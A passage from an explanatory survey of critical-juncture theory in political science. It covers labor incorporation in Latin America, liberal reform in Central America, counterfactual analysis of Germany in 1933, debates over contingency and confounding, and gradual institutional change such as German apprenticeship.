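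### From juncture to legacy in Mexico and Venezuela

In Mexico, the revolution that began in 1910 broke the landowners' hold on much of the countryside. The constitution of 1917 gave workers the right to organize and strike, and the revolution's leaders courted unions as allies in their fights with one another. The process reached its height under President Lázaro Cárdenas (1934–1940), who distributed about 18 million hectares of land, nationalized the oil industry, and in 1938 reorganized the ruling party into sectors, with one for workers and another for peasants.

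Venezuela followed a shorter and more violent course. The dictator Juan Vicente Gómez died in 1935, and the next two governments tolerated unions intermittently. In 1945 the party Democratic Action took power with the help of young officers. It encouraged unions and peasant leagues, introduced universal suffrage, and won the presidency in 1947 with about 74 percent of the vote. The army overthrew it less than a year later.

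Mexico's ruling party carried out the reaction itself, slowing land reform after 1940 and helping to remove left-wing union leaders later in the decade. In Venezuela, Democratic Action spent ten years underground or in exile. When the dictatorship fell in 1958, the party's leaders made a pact with their main rivals that left out the Communists, and they governed much more cautiously than before. Both countries ended up with a party near the center that still had the support of most organized workers and peasants.

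Several things then kept the arrangement in place. Mexican unions could sign contracts that obliged employers to dismiss anyone the union expelled, so leaders loyal to the party could get rid of their challengers. In Venezuela, unions received state subsidies and their leaders got seats in Congress. Peasants depended on officials for land and credit. In return, the parties could count on votes and wage restraint. Of Mahoney's four mechanisms, these mostly fit power and utility. Each year in office also gave the parties more favors to hand out and more people who depended on them.

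Venezuela's oil revenue is an obvious rival explanation. Year after year it paid for much of what the parties distributed, so the arrangement may have lasted because of a constant cause that had little to do with the 1940s. But Mexico exported little oil between the 1940s and the mid-1970s, and its ruling party still kept its ties to the unions. So oil was not necessary for this kind of legacy, although Venezuela's version may still have depended on it.

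In Argentina the legacy reproduced itself although almost nobody was content with it. The political scientist Guillermo O'Donnell called the country's politics after Juan Perón's fall in 1955 an "impossible game". The army would not let the Peronists govern, but other parties could hardly win without Peronist votes. Arturo Frondizi won the presidency in 1958 with Peronist support and let the Peronists run in provincial elections in 1962. They won the largest province, and the army removed him within days. Each round left the Peronists more aggrieved and the officers more convinced that they could not allow a free election.

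### Liberal reform in Central America

In *The Legacies of Liberalism* (2001), James Mahoney, who also distinguished the four mechanisms, applies a similar sequence of stages to Guatemala, El Salvador, Costa Rica, Honduras and Nicaragua. The five countries had belonged to one Spanish colony and then, briefly, to one federation. By the middle of the twentieth century, their regimes were among the most varied in the world. Mahoney traces the differences to the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when liberals took power and reformed agriculture and the state.

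"Liberal" here refers to politicians who wanted to reduce the power of the church, turn land into private property and expand exports, especially of coffee. In *Liberalismo radical, reformista y frustrado*, Mahoney (2011) distinguishes three types of liberalism by how far each transformed the state and the class structure.

| Type of liberalism | Countries | What happened | Regime by mid-century |
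|---|---|---|---|
| Radical | Guatemala, El Salvador | Rapid loss of communal land, large estates, coerced or closely policed labor, a strong army | Rule by the military |
| Reformist | Costa Rica | Gradual change, many small and medium farms, a weaker army | Democracy |
| Aborted | Honduras, Nicaragua | Reforms begin, but outside intervention helps to cut them short | Traditional dictatorship under personal rulers |

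The reforms led to the regimes only indirectly. In Guatemala and El Salvador, the new estates created a landed elite that relied on the army to control its workers. Attempts at democracy then provoked a violent response. Salvadoran officers overthrew an elected president in 1931 and killed thousands of peasants after an uprising the following month. In Guatemala, a 1954 coup organized by the United States ended ten years of elected government and a land reform. Costa Rica had a short civil war in 1948, but the winners abolished the army and, the next year, handed power to the elected president.

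Mahoney calls this kind of process, in which each event is a response to the one before, a reactive sequence. The final result may look nothing like the first step. Such a sequence is path dependent only in Sewell's broad sense, not in Pierson's narrow one. In Mahoney's cases, as in Collier and Collier's, reaction comes before reproduction.

The two studies differ most in how much they attribute to leaders. Collier and Collier found that the type of incorporation depended substantially on antecedent conditions, especially how firmly rural elites controlled the people who worked their land and how much influence those elites had in the state, but they did not think these conditions fully determined it. Mahoney gives more weight to the choices liberal rulers made at turning points, which opened some directions and closed others. A ruler who feared being overthrown might prefer quick reforms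 and a larger army regardless of the state of the coffee trade. Scholars throughout the field disagree about how open such moments were.

Nicaragua is the hardest case for an account based on leaders' choices. Its liberal president, José Santos Zelaya, was an energetic reformer, but the United States helped force him out in 1909 and later occupied the country. A leader's choice explains less if a foreign power can cancel it. Mahoney answers by treating the interruption as part of the path, since it left Nicaragua with neither the strong military state of Guatemala nor the smallholders and weak army of Costa Rica. This is plausible, but it adds a second cause to a study of only five countries.

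### What so few cases can show

The two studies match countries in opposite ways. Mahoney compares five similar countries, so their shared history as Spanish colonies cannot explain why they diverged. Collier and Collier often pair countries that had little in common. Argentina was rich, urban and full of European immigrants, while Peru was much poorer and had a large indigenous peasantry. Both ended in a stalemate between a populist party and the army, so neither wealth nor poverty can be the whole explanation for the stalemate. Argentina resembled Uruguay in wealth and immigration, but Uruguay's old parties survived and Argentina's lost most workers to Perón.

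Comparisons of this kind are good at refuting simple claims. Two countries with similar levels of economic development but different party systems are enough to cast doubt on the claim that development alone determines the party system. Such comparisons are much less good at refuting a claim that several causes worked together. Three yes-or-no causes can combine in eight ways, and the Latin American study has only eight countries, enough for one per combination, while the Central American study has fewer.

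Eight countries can be divided into four pairs in 105 ways. If the outcomes had nothing to do with incorporation, the pairs formed by outcome would match the pairs formed by type of incorporation only once in 105 times. For Mahoney's five countries, divided into two pairs and a single case, the figure is one in 15. These figures show how strong the match between junctures and outcomes could be at best, since they are valid only if the researchers fixed their categories before they knew the outcomes. Historians always know the outcomes, and a little freedom in drawing the categories makes a perfect match much easier to find.

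Argentina's classification can depend on how incorporation is defined. Some specialists date its start there to the 1930s, when conservatives governed, rather than to Perón's rise in the 1940s. On that dating, Argentina might look more like a case of state control and would no longer belong with Peru. Peru's dating is also open to question, because President Augusto Leguía took significant steps toward labor in 1919 and 1920. Collier and Collier considered both episodes and decided that neither was an incorporation period. Leguía's two years of initiatives are hard to call a sustained attempt. Their glossary of definitions lets readers check whether Collier and Collier applied the same standard to Uruguay in 1903 and Argentina in 1943.

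Antecedent conditions are a more serious problem. Suppose strong rural elites made both state control of unions and later coups more likely, by separate routes. The type of incorporation would then be correlated with coups even if it had no effect on them. A researcher could try to separate the two explanations by comparing countries with similar rural elites but different types of incorporation, but there are few such countries among the eight. Collier and Collier find that antecedent conditions largely predict the type of incorporation, which makes their account of its origins more convincing but the juncture's independent effect harder to establish.

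The countries also influenced one another and faced the same outside pressures. The armies of Peru and Venezuela overthrew their governments within a month of each other in late 1948, and Chile banned its Communist Party the same year. The start of the Cold War may explain this timing better than anything that happened during incorporation, but it is less helpful in explaining why Mexico made a similar turn without a coup. Ruth Collier returned to the problem in a chapter on the 1940s for Collier and Munck's 2022 volume, which weighs historical causes against more immediate ones.

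Collier and Collier defend their argument against these rival explanations mainly with detailed evidence from within each country. They drew on several dozen studies of single countries, most of which made the same kind of argument without using the term "critical juncture". If Argentine unions turned Peronist because of what Perón did for them, there should be evidence that union leaders weighed his offer, that members joined in large numbers afterwards, and that military officers in 1955 acted out of fear of his alliance with the unions. The strength of such evidence does not depend on the number of countries compared, though using it requires judgment about which documents matter. It can establish the links from juncture to reaction fairly well, but it is less suited to showing that a different kind of incorporation would have led to a different outcome.

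### How the legacies ended

The Latin American legacies lasted for decades rather than centuries. The time between the end of incorporation and the coup that brought down the party system was 19 years in Brazil and 42 years in Chile. Mexico's ruling party held the presidency for 60 years after Cárdenas left office. How long a legacy lasted also depends on which institution is considered. Brazil's labor code of 1943 has outlasted two dictatorships and several party systems, and the compulsory union dues of the Vargas era lasted until 2017. Peronism is still a major party, although what it stands for has changed several times.

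In Central America, only Costa Rica's regime has survived since the mid-twentieth century. A revolution ended the Somoza family's rule in Nicaragua in 1979. By the mid-1990s, Nicaragua, El Salvador and Honduras had moved to competitive elections, and Guatemala's military officers were gradually giving up power to elected politicians.

Looking back on two decades of research in *Pitfalls and Opportunities*, the political scientist Kenneth Roberts (2017) argues that the turn to free markets undermined the labor-based party systems. From the 1930s on, governments had protected domestic industry with tariffs, run many companies themselves and regulated wages. This gave parties jobs and benefits to offer union members. The debt crisis of the 1980s made the model unaffordable, and by the early 1990s every country in the region had adopted market reforms. The reforms directly undercut the policies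 that had sustained the legacy, which is the kind of disruption Pierson's account would lead one to expect.

Parties fared very differently afterwards, which Roberts attributes to who carried out the reforms. In Brazil, Chile and Uruguay, conservatives introduced them and a major party of the left opposed them. Voters could tell the parties apart, and those who disliked the reforms had an established party to vote for. The left later won elections and governed moderately. In Venezuela, Argentina, Bolivia and Ecuador, populist or center-left parties introduced the reforms themselves, which left discontented voters without a major party to support. These voters protested and eventually backed new or more radical movements, and the old party systems wholly or partly broke down.

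Venezuela is the most dramatic example. President Carlos Andrés Pérez of Democratic Action campaigned on memories of the oil boom, then announced market reforms shortly after taking office in 1989. Riots broke out, and the security forces killed hundreds of people. Democratic Action and its main rival had won about 93 percent of the presidential vote between them in 1988, but won only about 46 percent in 1993. In 1998 voters elected Hugo Chávez, who had led a failed coup six years earlier. The rival party's fall supports Roberts's view that the damage spread through the whole system. When a party abandons its program, it confuses its own supporters and also removes its opponents' best reason for voting against it.

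In the first draft of the book, Roberts attributed the outcomes to antecedent conditions, chiefly whether a country already had a party system that mobilized labor. After seeing how the reactions of the 2000s diverged, Roberts came to think that the political alignments during the reforms were decisive and that earlier conditions had not determined those alignments.

The older explanation still has some support. Five of Roberts's seven countries also appear in *Shaping the Political Arena*. In the three where party systems stabilized, the state or a traditional party had incorporated the labor movement. In Venezuela and Argentina, where party systems did not stabilize, populists had done so. In these five cases, the juncture of the early twentieth century perfectly predicts the result of the later one, because only a country with a large populist party could have one that reversed its own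 policies.

Mexico is a better test because it had the same type of incorporation as Venezuela and its ruling party also introduced the reforms. But part of that party's left wing broke away in 1987 and soon formed a substantial opposition party. The old ruling party lost the presidency in 2000, but the main parties continued to dominate elections until 2018. The difference between the two countries fits Roberts's emphasis on whether the left had an opposition party to turn to, although this is only one pair of countries.

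### Naming new junctures

Collier and Collier wrote half a century or more after most of their junctures. Roberts began in the 1990s, when the old order had clearly collapsed but no stable order had replaced it, and he had to wait for the reaction to run its course before the different paths became visible. Even so, Collier and Munck report that two other political scientists, Taylor Boas and Robert Kaufman, argued that later events might weaken the case for calling the market reforms a critical juncture. Kaufman would call some episodes "great transformations" instead.

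Events have given this caution some support. Roberts expected competition between left and right to endure as the main legacy of the reforms, even after the left lost office. That competition has endured, but some of the parties that were supposed to organize it no longer do. In Brazil, Jair Bolsonaro won the presidency in 2018 as the candidate of a previously tiny party. Chile had mass protests in 2019, and neither candidate in its 2021 presidential runoff came from the coalitions that had governed since 1990. Of the three countries where the reforms were supposed to have stabilized the party system, only Uruguay still fits well.

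Roberts partly answers this by saying that a critical juncture need not end in a stable institution. Some countries may change gradually afterwards, and others may keep replacing one arrangement with another, which Steven Levitsky and María Victoria Murillo call serial replacement. Comparing countries can still show how one shock led to all three outcomes. But if endless replacement counts as a legacy, requiring a critical juncture to leave a legacy rules out little. O'Donnell's Argentina met a stricter standard because its instability had a specific structure that kept recurring.

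*Critical Junctures and Political Development* (2025) compares five southern African countries where armed movements fought to end settler-colonial rule. It places the critical juncture in what it calls the liberation reform period, when the revolutionaries had taken over the state and were choosing what to reform and how. It attributes today's sharp contrasts in political regimes, inequality and national divisions to those choices. The design resembles Mahoney's, which also traces different regimes in five neighboring countries to a period of reform.

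An advantage of placing the juncture after the victory is that the reforms might explain why the five countries now differ. The liberation struggle alone cannot, because all five had one. But southern Africa's liberation movements came to power between 1975 and 1994, so these legacies are only about 30 to 50 years old, and several of the Latin American legacies looked secure at that age. The study also treats path dependence as gradual adaptation within limits rather than as inertia. This is probably closer to how countries develop, but it can be tested only if researchers specify in advance which changes would fall outside the limits.

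## Counterfactual studies: how open critical junctures were

Comparing countries can show that different choices came before different outcomes. But calling a period a critical juncture usually also means that the same country could have taken another course. This is a counterfactual claim, one about what would have happened if some event had gone differently. Nobody can observe the other course, so researchers have to judge from the historical record what options people had and where each would have led.

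Capoccia and Kelemen (2007) complained in *The Study of Critical Junctures* that scholars had studied in detail how institutions reproduce themselves but had paid little attention to how they begin. The economy, culture, ideology and existing organizations normally limit what leaders can do. At a critical juncture, these limits relax for a relatively short time, so powerful people have more options and their choices can have much larger consequences. Capoccia and Kelemen therefore define a critical juncture as a period when people's choices are markedly more likely to affect the outcome than they are before or after it.

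Capoccia and Kelemen's emphasis on powerful people departs from the economists' models. On Arthur's imaginary island, many small choices by drivers settled which side of the road everyone used. Capoccia and Kelemen point out that in much of Europe governments settled it. Paris adopted a keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread the French standard as far as Poland. Chance events can still matter in their account, mainly by influencing a few people's decisions.

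### Probability jump and temporal leverage

Capoccia and Kelemen propose two measures of how critical a juncture was. The probability jump is how much the probability of the outcome rises from its lowest point just before or during the juncture to its level at the end of the juncture. A jump counts for more if the final probability is close to 1. Temporal leverage is the length of the juncture's effect divided by the length of the juncture.

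Suppose a one-year constitutional convention raises the chance from 10 to 60 percent that a country will be a federation ten years later. When the ten years are almost over, a one-hour meeting raises the chance from 90 to 95 percent that parliament will approve the federation ten hours later. Temporal leverage, the length of the period that follows divided by the length of the event, is 10 in both cases, but the probability jump is 50 percentage points for the convention and only 5 for the meeting. To measure how critical a juncture is, Capoccia and Kelemen suggest a formula that divides the jump by one minus the natural logarithm of the final probability and multiplies the result by the natural logarithm of the temporal leverage. The convention scores about 0.76 and the meeting about 0.11.

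The formula is meant to clarify what historians disagree about when they argue over which event mattered more. Historians aren't expected to calculate the scores, since nobody can assign precise probabilities to past events. The logarithm keeps very old events from scoring highest merely because they are old.

Temporal leverage is the length of a juncture's legacy divided by the length of the juncture, so it strongly favors short junctures. Mexico's incorporation of labor took 23 years, and the ruling party then held the presidency for another 60, a leverage of about 2.6. The negotiations that brought Hitler to power took a month and his regime lasted twelve years, a leverage of 144, although the Mexican legacy lasted five times as long. Capoccia and Kelemen accept this because they think old constraints are likely to return during a long juncture. Their measure helps identify moments when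 a few decisions mattered a great deal, but it is a poor guide to how long the results lasted.

### Near misses

A juncture can be critical without ending in change if openness is what makes it critical. Capoccia and Kelemen also count near misses, in which change was possible and seriously considered but the old institution survived. Suppose that a democracy's chance of surviving the next decade drops from 95 to 40 percent during a crisis and then returns to 95. Comparing the periods before and after the crisis would show no effect, but the probability jump, measured from the lowest point, is 55 points.

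Studying near misses also helps researchers avoid mistaking a feature shared by failed cases for a sufficient cause of failure. Some democracies with large extremist parties survived the period between the world wars, so someone who studied only those that collapsed might wrongly conclude that such parties are always fatal. Capoccia's *Defending Democracy* (2005) compares both groups. One of the survivors was Finland, where armed supporters of the far-right Lapua movement gathered at Mäntsälä in 1932 and demanded a new government. President Pehr Evind Svinhufvud, who had won office with the movement's support, told them over the radio to go home. The revolt collapsed, and the authorities banned the movement.

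Capoccia and Kelemen limit the category to cases where people considered a plausible change and rejected it while the outcome was still very uncertain. This excludes a crisis in which nobody with power thought of changing the institution. Without such a limit, the category could easily become too broad, since almost any crisis might have ended differently in some way.

### Germany in January 1933

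Capoccia and Kelemen treat *Hitler's Thirty Days to Power* (1996) as a model counterfactual study. In it, the historian Henry Ashby Turner examined the month before Hitler became chancellor of Germany. The German parliament could no longer support a stable government, and chancellors relied on President Paul von Hindenburg's emergency powers. Turner judged that earlier events had already ruled out a return to full democracy, but that military rule was still a real alternative to a Nazi regime.

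In Turner's account, the chancellor, General Kurt von Schleicher, had little support in parliament. His predecessor, Franz von Papen, resented him and negotiated secretly with Hitler. In late January Schleicher asked Hindenburg to dissolve parliament and postpone the election beyond the constitutional limit. Hindenburg refused and Schleicher resigned. Papen then persuaded Hindenburg to appoint Hitler at the head of a cabinet made up mostly of conservatives, who expected to control him. Turner found that barely a dozen people made the decisions that mattered.

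This month counts as a critical juncture only if those people were free to decide differently and a different decision could have changed the outcome. If powerful interests had been directing them from behind the scenes, their choices would have mattered little. Turner used previously unavailable documents to argue that the people involved followed their own inclinations. He also thought that a military government could have lasted. The army was able to keep order, many officers disliked Hitler, and the Nazi share of the vote had dropped from 37 percent in July 1932 to 33 percent in November.

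Capoccia and Kelemen take their rules for credible counterfactuals from earlier work. The alternative should be one that the people involved had available, considered and narrowly rejected. It should change as little of the historical record as possible and be consistent with theory. The outcome should also follow soon enough that other things could plausibly have stayed the same.

The counterfactual in which Hindenburg grants Schleicher's request meets these rules fairly well, because Hindenburg considered the request and only one decision would have to change. Removing the Great Depression from Germany's history would require changing much of the world's economic history. If the shell that wounded Hitler in 1916 had killed him, the change would have been small at first, but more than sixteen years of politics would then have unfolded differently in ways nobody can specify.

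Historians may have as much evidence about a rejected option as about the chosen one, because letters and minutes often record both. They have much less evidence about what would have followed from the rejected option. Suppose Hindenburg had agreed, and the army then had an 80 percent chance of keeping order. Suppose also that, if it did, the government had a 70 percent chance of lasting until Nazi support faded, and that, if it lasted, there was a 70 percent chance that no later chancellor would have brought Hitler into government. Each step is likely, but the chance of all three is about 39 percent. Turner therefore has stronger evidence that Hindenburg had a choice than that a different choice would have kept the Nazis out of power.

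An event can also be indispensable without being a critical juncture. Capoccia and Kelemen give the example of the European Court of Justice, which ruled in 1963 and 1964 that individuals could rely on European law in national courts and that this law overrode conflicting national law. The legal order that developed depended on these rulings, but the court had a lasting interest in making them and a steady supply of cases, so it might well have made them later if it had not done so then.

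Capoccia and Kelemen consider Article 177 of the Treaty of Rome, which took effect in 1958, more critical. It allowed national courts to refer questions to the European court, and these referrals supplied the cases. The negotiators might easily have left it out. A low-level German customs official had suggested it, and the governments did not foresee its effects. The example fits poorly with a theory that emphasizes powerful decision-makers, because the official's suggestion is more like the dog in the road on Arthur's island than Hindenburg's choice of chancellor.

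### When earlier conditions do much of the work

Other scholars accept that people make choices at critical junctures but doubt that those choices explain why countries end up so different. Dan Slater and Erica Simmons (2010) stress "critical antecedents", differences between countries that existed before a shared juncture and combined with events during it to produce different outcomes. Collier and Munck explain that these antecedents can affect both the options people face and the long-term results.

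In *Why Nations Fail* (2012), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson illustrate this with the Black Death, the plague that spread across Europe from 1347 and killed perhaps half the population in many places. Before it arrived, lords in both Western and Eastern Europe controlled much of the peasants' labor. The plague made workers scarce, which should have helped the survivors bargain for better terms. In England, a 1351 statute failed to keep wages at their old level for long, and serfdom gradually disappeared. In the East, lords eventually responded by forcing peasants to work more. Peasants in Mecklenburg, in what is now northeastern Germany, owed a few days of unpaid work a year in 1500, one day a week by 1550 and three days a week by 1600.

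Acemoglu and Robinson argue that Western and Eastern Europe differed only slightly before the plague, but enough that it could push them in opposite directions. In the East, lords were somewhat better organized and had larger estates, and towns were weaker. Peasants who could escape to a town or a rival lord could use the shortage of workers to demand more. Where lords cooperated and peasants had nowhere to go, the same shortage gave lords more reason to tie them to the land.

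This account still implies counterfactuals, although it doesn't depend on any one person's decision. Without the plague, the differences between East and West might have remained small. If Eastern towns had been stronger when the plague came, the East might have developed more like the West. Researchers would have to test these claims by comparing places whose towns and lords differed, rather than by studying records of individual decisions.

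There are two reasons for caution. First, most of the tightening in Mecklenburg came more than 150 years after the plague, when growing grain exports to the West gave lords another reason to demand unpaid work. Second, any two regions differ in many small ways, so a historian who knows how they diverged can always find an earlier difference that seems to explain it. The argument is more convincing if the same difference predicts what happened in places the historian has not yet examined.

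Explanations of this kind can keep going further back. According to Collier and Munck, Robinson's later chapter on the colonization of the Americas attributes part of the divergence between North and Spanish America to institutional differences among Britain, Spain and Portugal, and traces those differences to the collapse of the Western Roman Empire. Munck would stop at a rapid break that introduced something new and lasting. This is a sensible rule for where to begin, although earlier conditions may still have shaped the break.

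Soifer's *What is a Critical Juncture?* (2009) offers a way to combine the two views. Permissive conditions loosen the constraints on what people can do. While those constraints are loose, productive conditions produce the differences between cases. In the plague example, the labor shortage was a permissive condition, and the relative strength of lords and towns was a productive one. In Germany, the breakdown of parliamentary government was permissive, and the negotiations around Hindenburg were productive. If only permissive conditions are present, a crisis may pass without much change. The distinction doesn't settle whether choices or earlier conditions matter more, and Capoccia notes that Soifer deliberately takes no position.

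Capoccia answers those who emphasize earlier conditions by arguing that favorable conditions often fail to produce the expected institution. Demand for parliamentary reform in Britain dated from the mid-eighteenth century and rose and fell with economic distress and war. The sociologist Thomas Ertman therefore explains the Reform Act of 1832 by political decisions between 1827 and 1835, especially those of the Duke of Wellington and Robert Peel, rather than by a steady build-up of pressure.

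Political decisions can also lead to an outcome that nobody wanted. The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas found that both the Catholic Church and conservative politicians in nineteenth-century Europe opposed the creation of Catholic parties. Such parties nevertheless emerged in several countries as a result of the steps each side took against anticlerical liberals. No such party emerged in France, although the social conditions there were right for one. These cases show that earlier conditions were not enough to determine the result. The conditions still mattered, since Wellington and Peel would have had little to decide if nobody had been demanding reform.

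### The dispute over contingency

Some scholars, including Capoccia, Kelemen and Mahoney, make contingency part of the definition of a critical juncture. Rachel Beatty Riedl and Kenneth Roberts, like Collier and Munck, prefer to investigate contingency case by case. In a chapter of Collier and Munck's 2022 volume, Riedl and Roberts call a juncture "generative" if contingent choice plays the larger part and "activating" if earlier conditions do.

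Dunning (2017), in *Contingency and Determinism in Research on Critical Junctures*, also argues that researchers should use methods that allow them to find either contingency or determinism. Dunning objects to the view, which Mahoney defended in 2008, that the real probability of an outcome in a single case is always 1 or 0, because it either happened or did not. If that were right, a jump in probability in one country would be meaningless. Dunning replies that people sensibly judge how probable single outcomes were all the time. For example, officers reviewing a successful military mission want to know whether it was likely to succeed or merely lucky.

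García-Montoya and Mahoney (2019), in *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis*, define a critical event as one that was both contingent and causally important. An event is contingent if it was not expected under a clearly stated theory or other basis for expectations. They measure contingency by imagining many possible versions of the case and estimating the share in which the event does not happen.

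An event's causal importance depends on how close it came to being necessary or sufficient for the outcome. To judge whether Hitler's appointment in January 1933 was necessary for a Nazi dictatorship, a researcher would look for the smallest change to history that removes the appointment but still leads to the dictatorship, such as Hindenburg appointing Hitler a few months later. To judge whether it was sufficient, the researcher would keep the appointment and look for the smallest change that prevents the dictatorship, such as the army removing Hitler soon afterwards. If small changes are enough, the event was less important. García-Montoya and Mahoney require a score well above 50 percent for either necessity or sufficiency, and well above zero for both.

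The percentages can look more exact than they are, because nobody can count possible worlds. They are useful mainly because a researcher has to state which alternatives would undermine the claim in order to estimate them. García-Montoya and Mahoney also warn that critical events may not explain most outcomes. Many small, unsurprising causes pushing in the same direction can have a large effect without any critical event.

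Much of the disagreement over definitions is about words rather than facts. Contingency means real choice for Capoccia and Kelemen and unexpectedness for García-Montoya and Mahoney. An event can involve one without the other, since a leader may be free to refuse an offer that everyone expects the leader to accept, and a sudden illness can be unexpected without involving any choice. Suppose historians agreed that the Black Death had set Eastern and Western Europe on different courses and that no leader could have prevented it. Collier and Munck could call this a critical juncture and Capoccia and Kelemen could not, even if they all agreed on the facts. Collier and Munck also require a legacy, so a near miss, meaning a crisis that left everything as it was, would not be a critical juncture for them, though they could still use it as a comparison.

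How researchers define a critical juncture affects which cases they collect. Those who look only for moments of free choice will tend to find that choice matters, while those who look only for events with lasting effects will miss crises that had none. Other disagreements are about evidence, so no definition can settle them. For example, historians can disagree about whether Hindenburg might have granted Schleicher's request, or about how much towns and lords differed across Europe before the plague.

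### Earlier causes of both the choice and the outcome

In the Latin American study, strong rural elites might have made both state control of unions and later coups more likely. This kind of problem, which statisticians call confounding, can arise under any of these definitions. David Waldner discusses it in another chapter of the 2022 volume and calls the indirect connection between the choice and the outcome a backdoor path.

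Suppose that 100 rich and 100 poor countries each adopt either a parliamentary or a presidential constitution. Eighty of the rich countries and 20 of the poor ones choose a parliamentary system. Democracy survives in 80 percent of rich countries and 20 percent of poor ones, whichever constitution they have. It therefore survives in 68 of the 100 parliamentary countries and 32 of the 100 presidential ones. The constitution appears to matter a great deal, although in this example wealth explains the entire difference.

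According to Waldner, qualitative researchers have largely overlooked this problem. They usually trace the steps from a choice to its supposed result, but even a careful account of those steps may not reveal an earlier cause of both. Waldner thinks some well-known studies of critical junctures have not dealt with the problem adequately.

Waldner points out that making contingency part of the definition of a critical juncture is no evidence that anything like a lottery took place. If countries had drawn their constitutions by lot, wealth could not have influenced which one they got. Without a lottery, even a choice that surprised every theorist may have reflected some feature of the country that also affected what followed.

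Detailed narrative helps most when it shows that a decision depended on something that had little to do with the country's long-term prospects. Papen's resentment of Schleicher may be an example, because a personal grudge probably would not by itself have determined whether German democracy recovered. Hindenburg's distrust of parliament is less helpful, since many other powerful Germans shared it and it could have harmed democracy whoever became chancellor.

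### Why confirmation usually has to wait

Collier and Munck require a critical juncture to leave a legacy, so nobody can confirm one while it is happening. Capoccia and Kelemen also count near misses, in which change was possible but did not happen. Even on their definition, though, a juncture ends only when choices become less influential again, which takes time to establish. If a one-year juncture happened five years ago, its temporal leverage (the duration of its effects divided by its own duration) can be no more than about five so far, and nobody can yet know whether it will reach fifty. The same uncertainty applies to claims that AI policy is now at a critical juncture.

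Taylor Boas, another contributor to the 2022 volume, notes that early evidence can count against a supposed juncture. If countries changed only gradually, or all in the same way, no juncture can have set them on different courses. Confirming a juncture is harder. Timothy Scully examined whether Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship in Chile (1973–1990) had destroyed the strong political center that had survived three earlier junctures. He concluded that it had not, though then-recent changes to the election laws made the evidence ambiguous. The old coalitions did not reach the 2021 presidential runoff, which suggests that even thirty years may be too short for a firm answer.

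Waiting also makes it harder to judge how open a situation was, because once people know how events turned out, the result tends to look more inevitable than it was. Turner made this criticism of historians who explain the past entirely by impersonal forces. The best evidence of openness therefore comes from records made at the time, such as minutes showing what leaders considered and forecasts written before anyone knew the result. Evidence about the legacy can come only later, often after the people who made the choices have died.

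## Histories of gradual change and institutional breakdown

By the time researchers can confirm that a critical juncture left a legacy, the institution may be very different from the one its founders created. The British House of Lords never broke down, but its role in politics has changed greatly. Some historical institutionalists think such cases are common enough to cast doubt on the model of short openings followed by long stability. They think people constantly remake institutions that look stable from the outside.

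In *Institutional Change in Advanced Political Economies* (2005), Streeck and Thelen complained that scholars of rich democracies tended to understate how much was changing, or treated every change as a minor adjustment that kept the old system going. Mahoney and Thelen developed the argument in 2010, starting from the observation that most institutions benefit some people more than others. Those who lose have a reason to seek change, so those who gain have to keep working to prevent it. Their example of this work is Suharto's long rule in Indonesia. The political scientist Dan Slater found that it lasted because Suharto kept assembling new coalitions, not because power automatically brought more power.

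### Four kinds of gradual change

Mahoney and Thelen distinguish four kinds of gradual change by what happens to the old rules.

In displacement, new rules replace the old ones. A revolution can cause displacement within weeks, but it can also happen gradually. In China, markets developed in competition with state planning, and the planned economy became less important as more people moved to the markets.

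In layering, people add new rules to old ones that they can't remove. Social democrats across Europe stopped conservatives from dismantling public pensions but could not stop them from introducing voluntary private pensions alongside the public ones. The conservatives hoped the balance would eventually shift toward the private schemes.

In drift, the rules stay the same but their effects change because circumstances do. As Japan's population moved to the cities, the ruling Liberal Democratic Party avoided giving the cities more seats in parliament, so each rural vote counted for more. Inflation has a similar effect on any sum of money written into law. If prices rise by 3 percent a year, a fixed benefit loses half its value in about 23 years.

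In conversion, people use the old rules for a new purpose. The YMCA, for example, began with a mainly religious mission. As society became more secular, new leaders gradually turned it into a general community organization.

### German vocational training since 1897

The German apprenticeship system went through several of these changes. Thelen (2003) follows it for about a century in *Institutions and Social Change*. German apprentices learn mostly inside a firm and also attend a vocational school. Firms take apprentices voluntarily but train them to national standards set by committees of business and labor representatives (Thelen 2007). This helps with the risk that a firm may pay to train workers and then lose them to a competitor, which discourages training in many countries.

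An authoritarian government created the core of Germany's apprenticeship system to help contain the labor movement, although the system looks like something that unions and employers designed together. A reform of 1869 had allowed anyone to open a craft workshop and take apprentices. As the Social Democrats gained support, the imperial government came to see independent master craftsmen as a conservative counterweight. The Handicraft Protection Law of 1897 organized them into chambers with compulsory membership. A chamber could limit how many apprentices a workshop took, set the length of training, and stop bad workshops from training apprentices. Some historians think the government cared more about repairing apprenticeship than about politics. On either reading, it did not intend a partnership with unions, and the Social Democrats opposed the law.

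The law nevertheless shaped what unions wanted. British craft unions tried to limit apprenticeships so that skilled labor would stay scarce. German unions had little hope of doing the same because the chambers already regulated training, which was one reason they organized whole industries rather than single crafts. Many of their members held the chambers' certificates, and in 1913 about 80 percent of the metalworkers' union's members were skilled workers. The unions came to want a share in running the system rather than an end to it.

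The law did not cover factories. Machine builders such as M.A.N. and Borsig thought craft training was unsystematic, and from the 1890s they opened their own training workshops. But they had no power to certify the workers they trained. Parents often preferred a craft apprenticeship, because its certificate was required for some public jobs and for becoming a master. In 1908 machine builders and engineers founded a committee on technical education, known by its German initials as DATSCH. The large firms behind it looked down on the craft system, but they wanted the chambers of industry and commerce to have the same powers as the craft chambers.

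After the First World War, the unions and the machine builders nearly got a reform. In 1921 a joint body of business and labor proposed a single training framework for crafts and industry, overseen by equal numbers of employers and workers, but no law passed. The craft chambers opposed the plan because they wanted to keep their monopoly and their cheap apprentices. Coal and steel companies increasingly opposed it too, because they wanted to train workers for their own needs and keep unions out.

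Change continued without one. DATSCH wrote standard courses and standard descriptions of industrial trades, which many metalworking firms adopted voluntarily. The metalworkers' union regulated apprenticeship in 2.6 percent of its collective agreements in 1920 and in 45.7 percent in 1930.

The Nazi government wanted skilled workers for rearmament. It destroyed the unions, made DATSCH's standards binding, and in 1935 allowed the chambers of industry and commerce to certify workers on equal terms with the craft chambers. The number of apprentices taking the industrial examination rose from just under 24,000 in 1937 to more than 110,000 in 1939. The coal and steel companies disliked the common standards at first. They changed their minds when the German Labor Front, a Nazi party organization, tried to take over training, because employer-run chambers then looked like their best protection from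 the party.

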